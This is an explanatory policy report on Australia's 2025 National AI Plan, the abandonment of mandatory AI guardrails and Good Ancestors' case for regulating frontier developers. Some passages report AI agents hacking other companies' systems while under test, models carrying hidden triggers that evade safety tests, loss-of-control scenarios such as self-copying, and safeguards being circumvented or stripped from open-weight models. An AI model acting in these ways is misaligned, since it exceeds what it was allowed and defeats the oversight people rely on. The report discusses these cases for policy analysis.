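# Greg Sadler and Good Ancestors on Australia's National AI Plan and the dropping of mandatory guardrails

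## What did the government propose, and what did it decide in December 2025?

The National AI Plan is the Australian government's policy on artificial intelligence (AI). Tim Ayres, the minister for industry and innovation, and Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for the digital economy, released it on 2 December 2025. It has nine actions under three goals: capture the opportunities, spread the benefits and keep Australians safe. On safety, the government chose to rely on existing laws and a new AI Safety Institute (AISI), which will test AI models and advise ministers and regulators. Fifteen months earlier, it had proposed mandatory guardrails, meaning legally binding duties such as risk management, testing and human oversight, for those who build or use high-risk AI.

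Greg Sadler, chief executive of Good Ancestors, an Australian charity that works on AI policy, was among those pressing for binding rules. He is also spokesperson for Australians for AI Safety, a campaign that organises open letters and election scorecards. Good Ancestors took part in the 2024 consultation on the guardrails, and its page *Mandatory Guardrails* called the government's paper "a substantial increase in maturity" over an earlier one. Its *Australian AI Policy White Paper* covers a wider range of topics, including cybersecurity, tax and welfare, and a global AI treaty. Before the plan came out, Sadler had campaigned for a safety institute, which the government delivered, and a standalone Australian AI Act, which it did not.

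### The 2024 proposal

Ed Husic, then the minister for industry and science, launched the guardrails proposal on 5 September 2024. In *Press conference on AI guardrails policy*, he called AI "probably one of the most complex policy challenges" facing governments anywhere. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources set out the details in a proposals paper, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), which starts from the finding, drawn from consultation, that the current regulatory system was "not fit for purpose" for the distinct risks of AI. Many existing laws bind the deployer, the organisation that puts an AI model to use, but not the developer that built it. They also tend to apply only after someone has been harmed. The department wanted duties that apply before a product reaches the market, as they already do for medicines.

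Developers and deployers of high-risk AI would have had to:

1. publish an accountability process, with clear roles and a strategy for complying with the law
2. run a risk management process
3. secure their systems and govern the quality and origin of their data
4. test models before release and monitor them afterwards
5. keep a human able to oversee the system and step in
6. tell people when AI makes decisions about them, when they are dealing with an AI, and when AI produced what they are looking at
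7. give affected people a way to complain or contest an outcome
8. share information about data, models and risks along the supply chain
9. keep records that outsiders can check
10. carry out a conformity assessment, showing before release and periodically afterwards that they comply.

Much of this is ordinary corporate risk management, and the government issued a very similar list as a voluntary standard on the same day. A few details went further. Developers of general-purpose AI (models with many uses rather than one) would have had to test their models adversarially for dangerous capabilities. Anyone training a large state-of-the-art model with potentially dangerous emergent capabilities would have had to disclose the training run to the Australian government.

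The department proposed two ways for an AI system to count as high-risk. The first depended on how the system was used. An organisation would consider the risks to people's human rights, health or safety, and legal position, to groups, and to the economy, society, environment and rule of law, and then how severe and widespread the harm could be. Software that decides from a CV whether somebody suits a job would count as high-risk, but software that fills in payroll forms from attendance data probably would not.

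The second route was for general-purpose AI, because nobody can list in advance what such a model will do, and by the time a harm is foreseeable it may be too late to prevent it. The paper is unclear about which models this route would cover. In one place it limits the category to "advanced, highly-capable" models, but later the government proposes to apply the guardrails to all general-purpose models, which, read literally, includes many small and harmless ones. The department also asked respondents whether a threshold of computing power would work better. Frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, would be covered under any of these definitions.

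The department set out three options for the kind of law to write. Under the first, each agency would add the guardrails to its own existing laws, much as the Sunak government had planned in Britain. Businesses and regulators already know those laws, and government could learn as it went. But duties that apply before release could be added only where a law already allowed for them, and the department expected agencies to work in silos. The second option was framework legislation, a single Act containing the definitions and the guardrails, which would have no force until Parliament amended other laws to refer to it. This would make the definitions consistent, but existing laws that can't be applied to developers still couldn't be after adopting them.

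Only the third option, a new AI Act enforced by an independent regulator, would have put duties on developers across the whole economy. Its drawbacks were possible duplication of existing duties, harder coordination between regulators, and the time and money needed to find or create the regulator. The department proposed to limit the duplication by following a Canadian bill, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which exempts sectors whose own rules are already adequate. The department did not pick an option, though it fairly clearly favoured the third in its analysis.

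Consultation closed on 4 October 2024. The government had published 275 submissions by mid-October, according to *Taking responsibility*, a law firm's briefing on the proposal (Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis, 2024).

### The reversal

Ayres took over the portfolio from Husic in May 2025, and Husic then argued openly for the third option. "I reckon we should have at least our own AI Act," he told a business summit, according to InnovationAus' *Treasury hard heads holding back tech sector*, though he doubted that the government would pass one in its current term. In *Division in Albanese's Caucus as Government Moves to Halt AI Legislation*, he argued that a technology that will "likely touch every corner of the economy" needs an economy-wide framework up front, and dismissed the alternative as "Whac-A-Mole".

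The most developed argument on the other side came from the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser. Its *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), an interim report released on 5 August, recommended that the government pause the guardrails. The Commission argued that few of AI's risks are wholly new. AI makes existing problems such as deepfakes and scams cheaper and more common, so regulation should aim at the additional risk. In its view, some of that risk falls under existing law, perhaps after amendment. Some calls for new but technology-neutral law, which applies to conduct or harm whatever technology is involved, such as the 2024 ban on sharing sexual deepfakes. Only the remaining risk could justify rules specific to AI, and nobody can know what remains until agencies have checked their own laws for holes, which the Commission calls a gap analysis.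 It wanted these analyses finished, published and acted on first, with AI-specific regulation as "a last resort".

The Productivity Commission estimated that AI will probably add more than A$116 billion to Australian economic activity over a decade, and Commissioner Stephen King warned that economy-wide AI rules could leave the country "behind the curve". The estimate does not measure how much guardrails would reduce that gain, and there was little evidence on that question. A few companies and an industry body told the Commission that regulatory uncertainty was making firms hesitate, but the Commission conceded that it was hard to know whether this had reduced investment. One of those companies added that a lack of clear regulation also creates risks.

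The Commission's best example of needless burden was medical devices. The medicines regulator had found close parallels to all ten guardrails in its existing rules, so a device maker would have to prove the same thing twice. This is a fair worry, but medical devices are about the most favourable example the Commission could have chosen, because they already face demanding rules before they go on sale. The 2024 paper had also raised this problem and suggested exempting sectors that existing rules already cover.

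The Productivity Commission's claims about other countries were better supported. The European Union had passed an AI Act, but few others had followed. Japan's new law carried no penalties. Canada's bill, the source of the department's definition of general-purpose AI and much of its third option, had stalled in parliament. Since Australia imports most of its AI, the commissioners thought it should mostly adopt rules made elsewhere.

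The governing Labor party did not settle the matter quickly. The news report *Labor under pressure on plans to regulate AI as Coalition accuses government* said that the productivity minister, Andrew Leigh, favoured low intervention and the treasurer, Jim Chalmers, a "sensible middle path", while Ayres still described legislation as undecided. By 20 August the government was moving to drop a dedicated Act, according to Startup Daily's *The Australian government is backing away from its AI regulation plans* (2025), and Ayres was promising "an Australian approach". Also in August, Good Ancestors published its AI Legislation Stress Test, a survey of 64 experts on how well current measures handle five AI threats.

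The Productivity Commission had recommended pausing work on mandatory guardrails until the gap analyses were done, but they were not done when the plan came out. In August it had counted four publicly announced reviews, covering health care, medical devices, consumer law and copyright. None was about the dangerous capabilities of general-purpose models. The final version of *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), dated eight days after the plan, still urged the government to complete the reviews under way and start the missing ones immediately. By then the Commission was calling the guardrails the government's "previous proposal".

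### The plan's safety chapter

The third part of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *National AI Plan* (2025) covers Actions 7 to 9: mitigate harms, promote responsible practices and partner on global norms. The department also published this part separately, as *Keep Australians safe*. The word "guardrails" does not appear in it, and the government neither withdraws the 2024 proposal there nor explains what was wrong with it. This supports the complaint by Henry Fraser, a legal scholar at Queensland University of Technology, that the government abandoned the guardrails "with almost no explanation".

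Action 7 rests on Australia's "largely technology-neutral legal frameworks", with each agency and regulator staying responsible for AI harms in its own field. The government supports this approach with a list of work in particular areas. A Treasury review had found that consumers have the same protections for AI products as for any others, with minor points to clarify. Enforceable codes under the Online Safety Act cover some online harms, and further restrictions on "nudify" apps were under consideration. The attorney-general was revising privacy law, and the government had ruled out a copyright exception for text and data mining. The gap analysis becomes a standing arrangement in the chapter, under which regulators are to report any gaps they find to the AISI.

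Action 8 shows the change from 2024 most clearly. Part of the sixth guardrail would have required organisations to make their best efforts to label AI-generated content. Labelling is now advice in a voluntary guide for business. The government likewise promotes six "essential practices" for adopting AI, and promises to explain how existing laws, such as those on product liability, apply.

The government announced the AISI on 25 November, and Sadler welcomed it. Its remit seems broad for its budget. In *National AI Plan*, the media release for the launch, Ayres and Charlton committed A$29.9 million to set it up in early 2026. According to the department, the AISI will look at "upstream" risks, which arise from a model's capabilities and how developers build and train it, and "downstream" harms to the people who encounter AI in use. It will test models, publish research, work with its counterparts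 abroad and help regulators make sure that AI companies obey Australian law. The chapter gives it no enforcement powers of its own. If it finds something alarming in a model, it tells a minister or a regulator, who can then use any powers available under existing law.

Ayres prefers this arrangement partly for reasons of fairness. In a speech quoted by the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney (HTI 2025), he said the country must commit to sharing AI's benefits with everyone, "not just AI firms or big corporate players". The institute drew the opposite conclusion about regulation and asked for a proactive response. The plan gives three other reasons: existing regulators have the expertise, a flexible approach can keep up with the technology, and businesses need certainty before they invest.

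Ayres made the most direct statement in June 2026, when he told ABC News (2026) that he was "yet to be persuaded" that an Act written that year would be adequate for 2027, "let alone 2030". In his view, existing laws protect people well enough when regulators enforce them properly. The worry that technology will outpace legislation deserves to be taken seriously, because a statute that names particular technologies or capability thresholds can become outdated in a way that a law against misleading consumers does not. But the department had described the 2024 guardrails as duties that would evolve with the technology, so this is a stronger objection to a badly drafted Act than to having an Act at all.

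The chapter covers the most capable systems only briefly. It mentions "frontier AI" once, in a promise of decisive action "where necessary" as such systems emerge. It also makes one mention of artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking), as a future threat on which national security agencies will work with partners abroad. The Department of Home Affairs leads on AI and national security, and coordinates a group of agencies on AI and synthetic biology. The government would use its general crisis management framework for a major AI incident, and it promises to consider how that framework handles AI. The plan excludes the separate work of the defence, intelligence and law enforcement agencies, so outsiders cannot tell from it how much those agencies are doing.

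At the end of the chapter, the government pledges that "if more regulation is needed" to deal with bad actors or broader harms, it "will not hesitate to intervene". This keeps binding rules as an option, but the government has not said what evidence would show that they are needed, who would decide, or by when.

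## How did Sadler and Good Ancestors respond?

From 25 November 2025 to the end of January 2026, Sadler and Good Ancestors spoke publicly mostly about the AISI. They welcomed it, encouraged people to apply for its jobs and asked experts what would make them want to work there. No statement from either of them about the National AI Plan's reliance on existing laws or the missing guardrails is known from this period, though they may have made one that the press did not report.

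### The welcome for the institute

The government announced the AISI a week before it released the plan. The Australians for AI Safety campaign replied on the day of the announcement with *AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government's AI Safety Institute announcement* (2025).

Much of the optimism came from Sadler, who called an AISI "one of the key measures experts have been calling for" and said a world-leading one would give Australia the expertise to understand advanced AI and help prevent serious risks. He thanked the government for "taking concrete and credible action to keep Australians safe", and credited the people who had signed letters, made submissions and contacted their MPs. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, ran part of his comment alongside criticism from the opposition's industry spokesman, Alex Hawke, who said the new institute did not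 make up for "Labor's dithering".

The caution in the campaign's release came from other people. Michael Noetel, an associate professor at the University of Queensland, thought the AISI's leadership was one of the most important things to get right. Other parts of government already worked on current AI risks and on getting businesses to use AI, so he wanted the institute's head to focus on frontier safety and to have "credibility in Silicon Valley". He expected the institute to have to negotiate with AI companies for access to their models. This is a constraint because the plan gave the institute no enforcement powers.

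Alexander Saeri, who researches AI governance at the same university and at MIT, asked for the AISI to have a clear mission and enough money. He wanted it to concentrate on risks "likely to cause severe or even catastrophic harm", and to be able to afford scarce staff and the computing needed to test frontier models. The campaign noted that Britain's institute had £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. A week later, the Australian government committed A$29.9 million, less than a quarter of the British institute's annual budget.

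Australians for AI Safety also gave reasons for urgency. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all reported that year that their latest models crossed thresholds for helping people develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Earlier in November, Anthropic had disclosed that hackers linked to China had used its models for espionage. Jisoo Kim, the director of ClearAI, argued that an AISI could test such systems independently and tell the government "where the red lines should be". The campaign added that leading AI researchers put the probability of catastrophe at 10–50%, but it did not name them. A range that wide is better evidence of worry among some researchers than of the size of the risk.

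On 25 November the campaign mentioned guardrails twice. It recalled that in March hundreds of experts, public figures and citizens had asked for an AISI "alongside other measures, including guardrails for high-risk AI", and it ended by promising to keep advocating for "the appropriate regulation of high-risk AI". This was mild language, given that the press had been reporting since August that the government was backing away from a dedicated Act. But the plan was still a week away, Kim was looking forward to more details of the government's approach, and the campaign was celebrating getting one of the several things it had asked for.

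### After the plan

Much of the press coverage of 2 December contains no comment from Sadler, including The Guardian's *Labor rejects standalone AI legislation* (2025), Canberra Daily's *National AI plan must move fast to protect Australians* (2025) and Braue's *National AI Plan takes light-touch regulatory approach* (2025).

Good Ancestors published a recruitment post, *Join the founding team*, between the plan's release and 22 December. The post referred readers to the plan for authoritative information about the AISI and offered no opinion on the plan's merits. It argued that Britain and the United States have established routes into AI safety work, while Australia's are limited, so a good applicant in Australia is probably further ahead of the next-best candidate and makes more difference by taking the job. It added that good early staff attract more good staff, and that Australia has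 sometimes set rules that other countries copied, such as plain packaging for tobacco.

The jobs partly met the conditions that Noetel and Saeri had set. The department's advertisement, which Good Ancestors quoted, described work on weapons misuse, cyber capabilities, loss-of-control scenarios, influence operations and "broader systemic risks". This is close to the mission Saeri wanted, though wider. The general manager would need deep familiarity with technical AI and safety research, would build relationships with AI developers, and would advise the government on safety measures and regulation. This advisory role gives the appointment some bearing on the guardrails, because a general manager who thought existing law inadequate could tell ministers so.

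Credibility in Silicon Valley is harder to specify in a job description. The posts were also open only to Australian citizens, and Good Ancestors warned that the local pool of AI safety talent is "smaller than you'd think". It encouraged people to apply even if they did not meet every criterion, and offered to help with obstacles such as partner visas, relocation and security clearances.

Sadler was the advertised speaker at two online briefings for applicants, on 22 December and 6 January. Saleem wrote in a notice for them that Sadler had spent more than 15 years in the federal public service, including in senior national security roles and at Emergency Management Australia, where he designed exercises on catastrophic disasters. Good Ancestors had also worked with the British institute on tests of what AI models can do. This background fits his interest in an expert body inside government.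 But someone could help staff an institute whether or not they thought it needed a law behind it, so the recruitment drive isn't evidence of what Sadler thought about the loss of the guardrails.

### The survey of 139 professionals

Late in 2025 Good Ancestors polled 139 people with expertise in AI safety and policy about the AISI. According to Cyber Daily's *Survey* (2026), published on 13 January, the biggest attraction was the chance to build strong international connections, which 67.9% said would draw them, or people like them, to a job there. Another attraction was a clear mission to identify catastrophic risks, with a mandate to deal with them. Several respondents liked Australia's position as a trusted middle power, and one hoped the AISI would "break the US-China binary that dominates AI safety discourse". Another respondent thought Australia's experience with quarantine and agricultural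 pathogens would help it design tests for AI systems that could be used to create biological weapons.

Ninety per cent of respondents said an overly bureaucratic culture would be a deal-breaker, the highest share for any deterrent that Cyber Daily reported. That is a concern for an institute that sits inside a government department and hires through the ordinary public service process. More than half said funding below A$10 million a year would be a deal-breaker.

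The budget may fall below that level. If the A$29.9 million has to last for the four years that Australian budgets normally cover, it comes to about A$7.5 million a year. Failure First, a research project on how AI systems fail, thought the money would probably be spread this way. It also reported that 77% of the survey's respondents recommended at least A$25 million a year, and over half wanted more than A$50 million. These figures are second-hand and Cyber Daily did not report them, but they also suggest that the budget is less than most respondents wanted.

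Respondents favoured a less narrow mission than Saeri had. Asked what the AISI should work on, 58.2% chose both catastrophic frontier risks and broader problems such as privacy and bias. Another 30.6% chose catastrophic risks alone, and 11.2% chose only the broader harms. In total, nearly nine in ten wanted catastrophic risks included, and more than two-thirds wanted the broader harms included. The government gave the AISI roughly this combined remit, with its "upstream" and "downstream" work.

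Cyber Daily did not report how Good Ancestors found its respondents. People who answer a charity's questions about an institute it campaigned for are likely to support the institute already, so their complaints are more informative than their enthusiasm. They were also predicting what they would do about a job, and might act differently if offered one. Cyber Daily covered only questions about the AISI, so the reported results do not show what these experts thought of the decision on guardrails.

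### Other statements in January

Sadler was the guest on the 27 January 2026 episode of the podcast Burning Platforms. The published summary of Burning Platforms' *Long Game with Greg Sadler* (2026) gives only the topic he discussed with the panel, the existential risks of AI, and the teaser "it's not just AGI". It does not mention the National AI Plan. The panel, as listed in Per Capita's *Long Game with Greg Sadler* (2026), included Lizzie O'Shea, who chairs the advocacy group Digital Rights Watch, and the episode also covered the chatbot Grok and ChatGPT's move into health.

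In an article for the University of Queensland that month (2026), Noetel, an ally of the campaign, called more explicitly for mandatory safety testing of frontier systems, independent audits, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. He was speaking for himself, not for Good Ancestors. He argued that distrust, not over-regulation, holds people back from using AI. The campaign's November release had included some of his survey results, which found that 23% of Australians trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe and 90% said they would trust AI more if the country had an AISI. The second figure is weaker evidence because respondents were guessing how they would feel.

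### How other groups reacted

Other organisations responded to the plan immediately, some of them furiously. David Shoebridge, the Greens' digital rights spokesperson, told Cyber Daily (*Reactions to Labor's National AI Plan mixed*) that the government was "choosing corporate profits over community rights". He called the AISI a "toothless tiger" and complained about mental health and the use of Australians' data. John Pane, who chairs Electronic Frontiers Australia, compared the plan to the light-touch privacy principles of 2000, which he considers an abject failure, and asked for a law based on human rights and modelled on the EU's AI Act. His organisation, like Sadler, had earlier called for an AISI. Digital Rights Watch's *Media Release* (2025) called for separate AI legislation because of harms already happening, such as biased healthcare systems, sexual deepfakes and chatbots that encourage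 suicide.

Business groups were happier with the plan. DIGI, an industry association whose members include Meta, TikTok and Google, welcomed the plan's clarity and its focus on a "strong and safe AI ecosystem". Bawden (2025) reported in *Federal Government's AI plan 'abandons' safety guardrails* that the Business Council, which also supported an AISI, wanted a full gap analysis before anyone proposed expanding workplace protections. The unions were more positive than the Greens. Joseph Mitchell of the Australian Council of Trade Unions said the plan had workers' rights at its heart, but warned against letting AI go unchecked when employers had already used it to undermine wages and cut jobs.

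Academics were split on the decision. In Science Media Centre's *EXPERT REACTION* (2025), Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, welcomed the AISI ("Bravo!") but asked why the government had backtracked and whether it had learned nothing from social media. Paul Salmon, who studies safety in complex systems, found the decision disappointing because existing frameworks could not be relied on. Niloufer Selvadurai, a law professor, preferred building on existing law because this helps avoid gaps and overlaps. Javaan Chahl, an engineer, doubted that anyone could define AI precisely enough for a court without catching ordinary software. Rob Nicholls of the University of Sydney made perhaps the most useful objection, because he accepted the government's premise. He welcomed amending existing laws but saw very little political appetite for it, and thought delay would leave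 consumers and businesses without predictable rules. In *Australia's national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?*, a Conversation article also carried by the University of Melbourne, three academics said the government's approach was out of step with the more than 75% of Australians who want AI regulated.

Sadler agrees with the plan's critics on many points. The duties that Digital Rights Watch called basic, such as risk management and testing, were among the guardrails that he and Good Ancestors had supported. But he talks mainly about what frontier models might make possible, while the critics talked mainly about privacy, rights and jobs. This may help explain why he welcomed the AISI much more warmly than Shoebridge did, since testing models is most valuable when the harm has not yet happened and the government needs evidence of the danger. He had also been less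 hostile to existing regulators than some of the critics. In August 2025, more than three months before the plan, Good Ancestors' *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* described both sides of the argument as partly right, because existing regulation could deal with some risks if properly resourced, but some novel risks of general-purpose AI needed new measures.

The difference in focus would matter to anyone drafting an Act. Stronger privacy law might help someone refused a loan by an algorithm, but it would not make a developer check whether a new model can help design a pathogen. A law on testing frontier models would require that check but would not help the loan applicant.

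## Why do they say existing laws leave frontier risks uncovered?

Good Ancestors' case turns on who is able to prevent a harm. The charity built the argument between 2023 and September 2025, before the National AI Plan existed. In outline it runs:

1. Some serious harms originate in an AI model itself, whatever product it ends up in.
2. Only the model's developer can do much to reduce them.
3. Australian regulators oversee sectors and uses of AI, not models.
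4. So nobody in Australia is responsible for these harms.

Most of this holds up fairly well, though the word "only" claims more than the evidence supports.

### Harms that start in the model

Regulation is usually based on what a system is for. The charity Good Ancestors Policy asked for a second axis of risk in its submission to a state parliamentary inquiry, *Inquiry into Artificial Intelligence (AI) in New South Wales* (2023). This axis would cover dangers that come from the system itself rather than from a particular use. For example, a model that can help with a biological weapon has that ability even if nearly everybody uses it for homework and tax questions.

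The developers' own warnings about weapons in 2025 fit this argument. OpenAI added safeguards to GPT-5, but Good Ancestors pointed out in August that Britain's AI Security Institute had found several ways around them. Safeguards are weaker still on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and alter, and nobody can recall these models once people have copied them. *Horizon 2* (2025), the charity's cybersecurity submission to the Department of Home Affairs, cites research in which models complied with fewer than about 5% of dangerous requests as released, and about 95% after their safeguards were removed.

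Javaan Chahl, the engineer who defended the December 2025 decision, would probably dispute this step. In Scimex's *National AI plan shifts away from 'mandatory guardrails'* (2025), a collection of expert comments, he wrote that "we must distinguish the tool from the intent", since people weaponised information long before AI. That seems right for a scammer who uses a chatbot to write better emails, because fraud is already a crime. The distinction is less helpful for AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. Good Ancestors argued in August that an agent given a lawful goal by an honest user might break into a computer system to reach it. Cybercrime offences generally require both a guilty act and a guilty mind, and here nobody has the guilty mind.

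Something close to this has since happened. In August 2026, Frenkel reported in the New York Times article *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?* that a model OpenAI was testing had hacked another company, and that Anthropic had then disclosed a break-in by one of its own models. OpenAI's model was still under test, so a law that binds only deployers would not have applied. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre concluded that safety instructions are not enough, and that such models need secure test environments, monitoring and restricted access.

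### Who can reduce the risk?

In August 2025, Sadler said that holding Australian businesses responsible for risks they can't manage "is like telling Australians that they ...".

Suppose a bookkeeping firm in Ballarat buys access to an American model and uses it as an agent to pay clients' bills. The firm can cap the payments, limit which accounts the agent can reach, and have a bookkeeper approve anything unusual. It can't see the model's training data, retrain the model, or tell whether it would behave differently in a situation nobody tested. Anthropic researchers showed in 2024 that a model can pass safety tests and still misbehave when a hidden trigger appears, and in August 2025 Good Ancestors said there was no technical way to identify such models. If the agent sends a client's money to the wrong place, the client will go to the firm, and the developer's terms of service may leave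 the firm with the loss.

Good Ancestors' *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law*, submitted to a Treasury consultation that closed in November 2024, argues that businesses feel pressure to adopt AI even when they can't assess it, so a technology-neutral law that applies mostly to those businesses may not protect consumers in practice. The charity argues that the law has to give developers a reason to take safety engineering seriously.

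The comparison works for defects inside the model. But the Ballarat firm could still decide not to let an agent pay bills at all. It could also buy from a more careful developer, much as drivers who can't fit airbags can still choose a safer car. To choose well, it would need information that the developer holds, which is an argument for disclosure but doesn't show that only the developer can act.

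The comparison also leaves out the case that worries Good Ancestors most, in which somebody asks a chatbot directly for help with a biological attack. No Australian business needs to be involved, so there is no deployer to regulate, and criminal law mostly deals with the attacker, perhaps after the attack.

Chahl's doubt that a statute can define AI is a better objection here, because a law that puts duties on developers has to say who they are. Treasury's 2024 definition, which Clayton Utz's *Australia's AI regulatory landscape* reproduces, covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or recommendations. That seems broad enough to include a spam filter. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, said in a submission on an earlier government paper that developers could also modify their technology to fall outside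 the definition.

Good Ancestors shared some of this worry. According to *Mandatory Guardrails*, its 2024 submission supported duties on frontier developers but warned that a single set of rules for every model, developer and deployer would probably regulate some too much, others too little, or both. Good Ancestors attached a comparison of how the EU and Canada define high-risk and general-purpose AI. A duty that applies only to the most capable models doesn't need a definition of AI in general. It could use a threshold based on computing power, which the department had asked about, or on what a model can do in tests. Spam filters would fall well below either threshold. Lawmakers would have to update such thresholds, but that is a smaller problem than defining AI.

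### What the sector regulators cover

Good Ancestors concedes much of the government's case. "No one is disputing", Sadler said in August 2025, that the medicines regulator is best placed to manage AI in medical devices and the aviation regulator AI in aviation. The Strategist's *AI’s national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025), a 10 September article about the charity's expert survey, opens by granting that existing regulators have most AI risks under control. The published ratings cover only five threats that cut across sectors, so this looks more like a concession than a survey finding. The charity's narrower complaint is that no regulator has the job of understanding and dealing with general-purpose AI as such.

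The gap-by-gap approach that the law professor Niloufer Selvadurai prefers works when a regulator is responsible for the gap. The medicines regulator, looking for gaps in its own rules, will examine medical devices and has no particular reason to report that nobody checks chatbots for dangerous biological knowledge. Asking each regulator separately could miss the risks that none of them is responsible for, unless the AISI spots those itself.

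Her concern about overlap is a good argument against a broad Act that repeats what hospitals and airlines already do, but a weaker one against a duty that no regulator currently enforces. New legislation can also work alongside existing laws. The Human Technology Institute in Sydney (HTI, 2024) supported legislation for mandatory guardrails and wanted it to build on existing laws and enforcement mechanisms.

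### The AI Legislation Stress Test

Good Ancestors published its survey on 19 August 2025, with Sadler as lead author and Luke Freeman as co-author. The 64 respondents had expertise in AI, public policy, cybersecurity, national security and law. According to the release, they came from universities, law firms and AI labs. Neither the release, the Home Affairs submission nor the article in The Strategist explains how Good Ancestors recruited them.

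The respondents used a method from Britain's National Risk Assessment. For each threat, they judged whether current government measures were adequate, how likely the threat was to cause at least "moderate" harm in Australia within five years, and how bad the harm could be.

| Threat | Rated current measures inadequate | Thought at least moderate harm likely (a 55% chance or more) | Expected "significant" harm or worse if it happened |
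|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable agent actions: an agent tries to do what its user wants and fails harmfully | 78% | 71% | 48% |
| Unauthorised agent actions: an agent competently does something its user did not want | 80% | 47% | 43% |
| Open-weight misuse: people remove the safeguards from a downloadable model | 86% | 52% | 67% |
| Access to dangerous capabilities: a model gives more people expert help with cyberattacks or weapons | 84% | 33% | 77% |
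| Loss of control: a system escapes human control, for instance by copying or improving itself | 93% | 18% | 74% |

Few respondents chose the middle option on adequacy. For open-weight misuse, 5% called current measures moderately adequate and 8% called them adequate. For unauthorised agent actions, the figures were 9% and 11%.

Moderate harm started at about nine deaths or A$20 million in economic cost, and significant harm at 41 deaths or A$200 million. Severe harm meant 201 to 1,000 deaths or A$2–20 billion, and catastrophic harm meant anything above that. Good Ancestors described these as yearly figures for Australia. The respondents made dangerous capabilities their top policy priority. They rated the potential harm from these capabilities as severe overall, but 42% chose catastrophic, as did 54% for loss of control.

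The 42% is a share of respondents, not a probability, and it describes how bad things could get if the threat materialised. The Strategist article put the likelihood for dangerous capabilities at 40–50% and said the harm would be severe if it happened. Together, these figures do not imply a nearly even chance of hundreds of deaths a year, because the likelihood question set its threshold at moderate harm. That threshold, A$20 million over five years, is low for a national economy, and one badly behaved agent at a large company might cause that much harm.

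The article also compared loss of control with a pandemic in both likelihood and consequence. Unlike pandemics, loss of control has no history from which to estimate how often it happens, so the comparison is much less solid than it sounds.

The adequacy ratings matter most for the argument about law, but they are hard to interpret. A respondent might call current measures inadequate because the law has a gap, because regulators lack money, or because nothing Australia did would be enough. Only the first reason clearly supports passing an Act. Sadler was also campaigning for an Act before he published the survey, and the respondents may have been unusually worried to begin with, as in the later poll about the AISI. The ratings are too lopsided to be due to chance, but selection could explain a fair amount. They also predate the AISI, so they apply to the measures in place in August 2025.

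Good Ancestors presented the survey as an answer to the government's call for a gap analysis. The Productivity Commission, which wants AI-specific regulation only as a last resort, could reasonably reply that expert opinion is not a gap analysis. A proper gap analysis would take a scenario, such as a developer releasing a model that helps novices with weapons, and list which laws apply, who enforces them, and whether anyone could step in before the release. Good Ancestors did offer its scenarios to regulators and security agencies for this purpose.

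Good Ancestors also told Home Affairs in August 2025 that no regulation required anyone to assess models for dangerous information, or prohibited the release of models that pose these risks. A lawyer could refute this with a single counterexample, but the areas of law that the government listed in December, such as privacy, online safety and consumer protection, do not obviously contain one. This makes the claim better evidence of a gap than the 84% figure.

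Another problem is that leaving specific rules until last only makes sense when existing law can put things right afterwards, as it often can with a misleading advertisement or a faulty appliance. Courts can do little about a thousand deaths, and they can't retrieve an open-weight model once it has been released.

### The larger study led by MIT and Queensland researchers

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), provides newer evidence on responsibility. They asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 risks in a Delphi study, in which participants answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their ratings. The study ran for three rounds from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

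The experts gave developers of general-purpose AI a median responsibility rating of 4 or 5 out of 5 for nearly all the risks. Governments, regulators and standards bodies also got 4 or 5 for most of them. Members of the public affected by AI, who were among the most vulnerable, got 2 or 3. One participant argued that most of the emphasis should fall on "upstream" actors, as with social media platforms and misinformation.

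This supports a weaker form of Sadler's argument. The experts also gave deployers moderate to high responsibility for many risks, which doesn't fit the idea that only developers can help. And the study used a single rating to cover who ought to act, who is able to, and who contributes to the harm, so a high score for developers could reflect blame as much as ability.

The experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities by 2030 at 21.5% if governments and companies added no new AI-specific mitigations, and at about 12% if they made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than US$100 billion in losses worldwide, so these numbers aren't comparable with the Stress Test's. The financial threshold is also far easier to reach than the death threshold, and Saeri and colleagues accept that the harms at each level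 may not be equivalent.

The study discloses more than the Stress Test about how its experts were recruited. The researchers tracked 826 invitations, sent directly or after a colleague's nomination, and 163 of the invitees completed the survey. Other participants came through professional networks or a public self-nomination form. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer may be unusually concerned, and that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with good records do. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design, but the researchers report that it did not influence the results.

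The study doesn't independently confirm the Stress Test, though, because some of the same people, with similar ideas about AI risk, worked on both. Alexander Saeri, who led the study, had contributed to the Stress Test. Michael Noetel, another of the study's core researchers, is an ally of the Australians for AI Safety campaign. Sadler is among the study's many listed authors, most of whom took part as panellists, but one panellist in 272 can't have moved the averages much.

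### Can a small country bind foreign developers?

Loss of control received the worst adequacy rating in the Stress Test, and is probably the threat Australian law can do least about. The companies racing to build artificial general intelligence are mainly American and Chinese. ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, notes that the country has "limited regulatory clout regarding AI". MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the Delphi study, adds that if one country regulates dangerous capabilities and others don't, the world might still be at risk.

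Regulation might also keep useful products out of Australia. ITIF, an American think tank, said in its *Comments to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources* (2024) that large technology companies had delayed or withheld their latest models from Europe, and that Australia risked the same. Australia is a much smaller market than Europe, so companies would lose less by skipping it.

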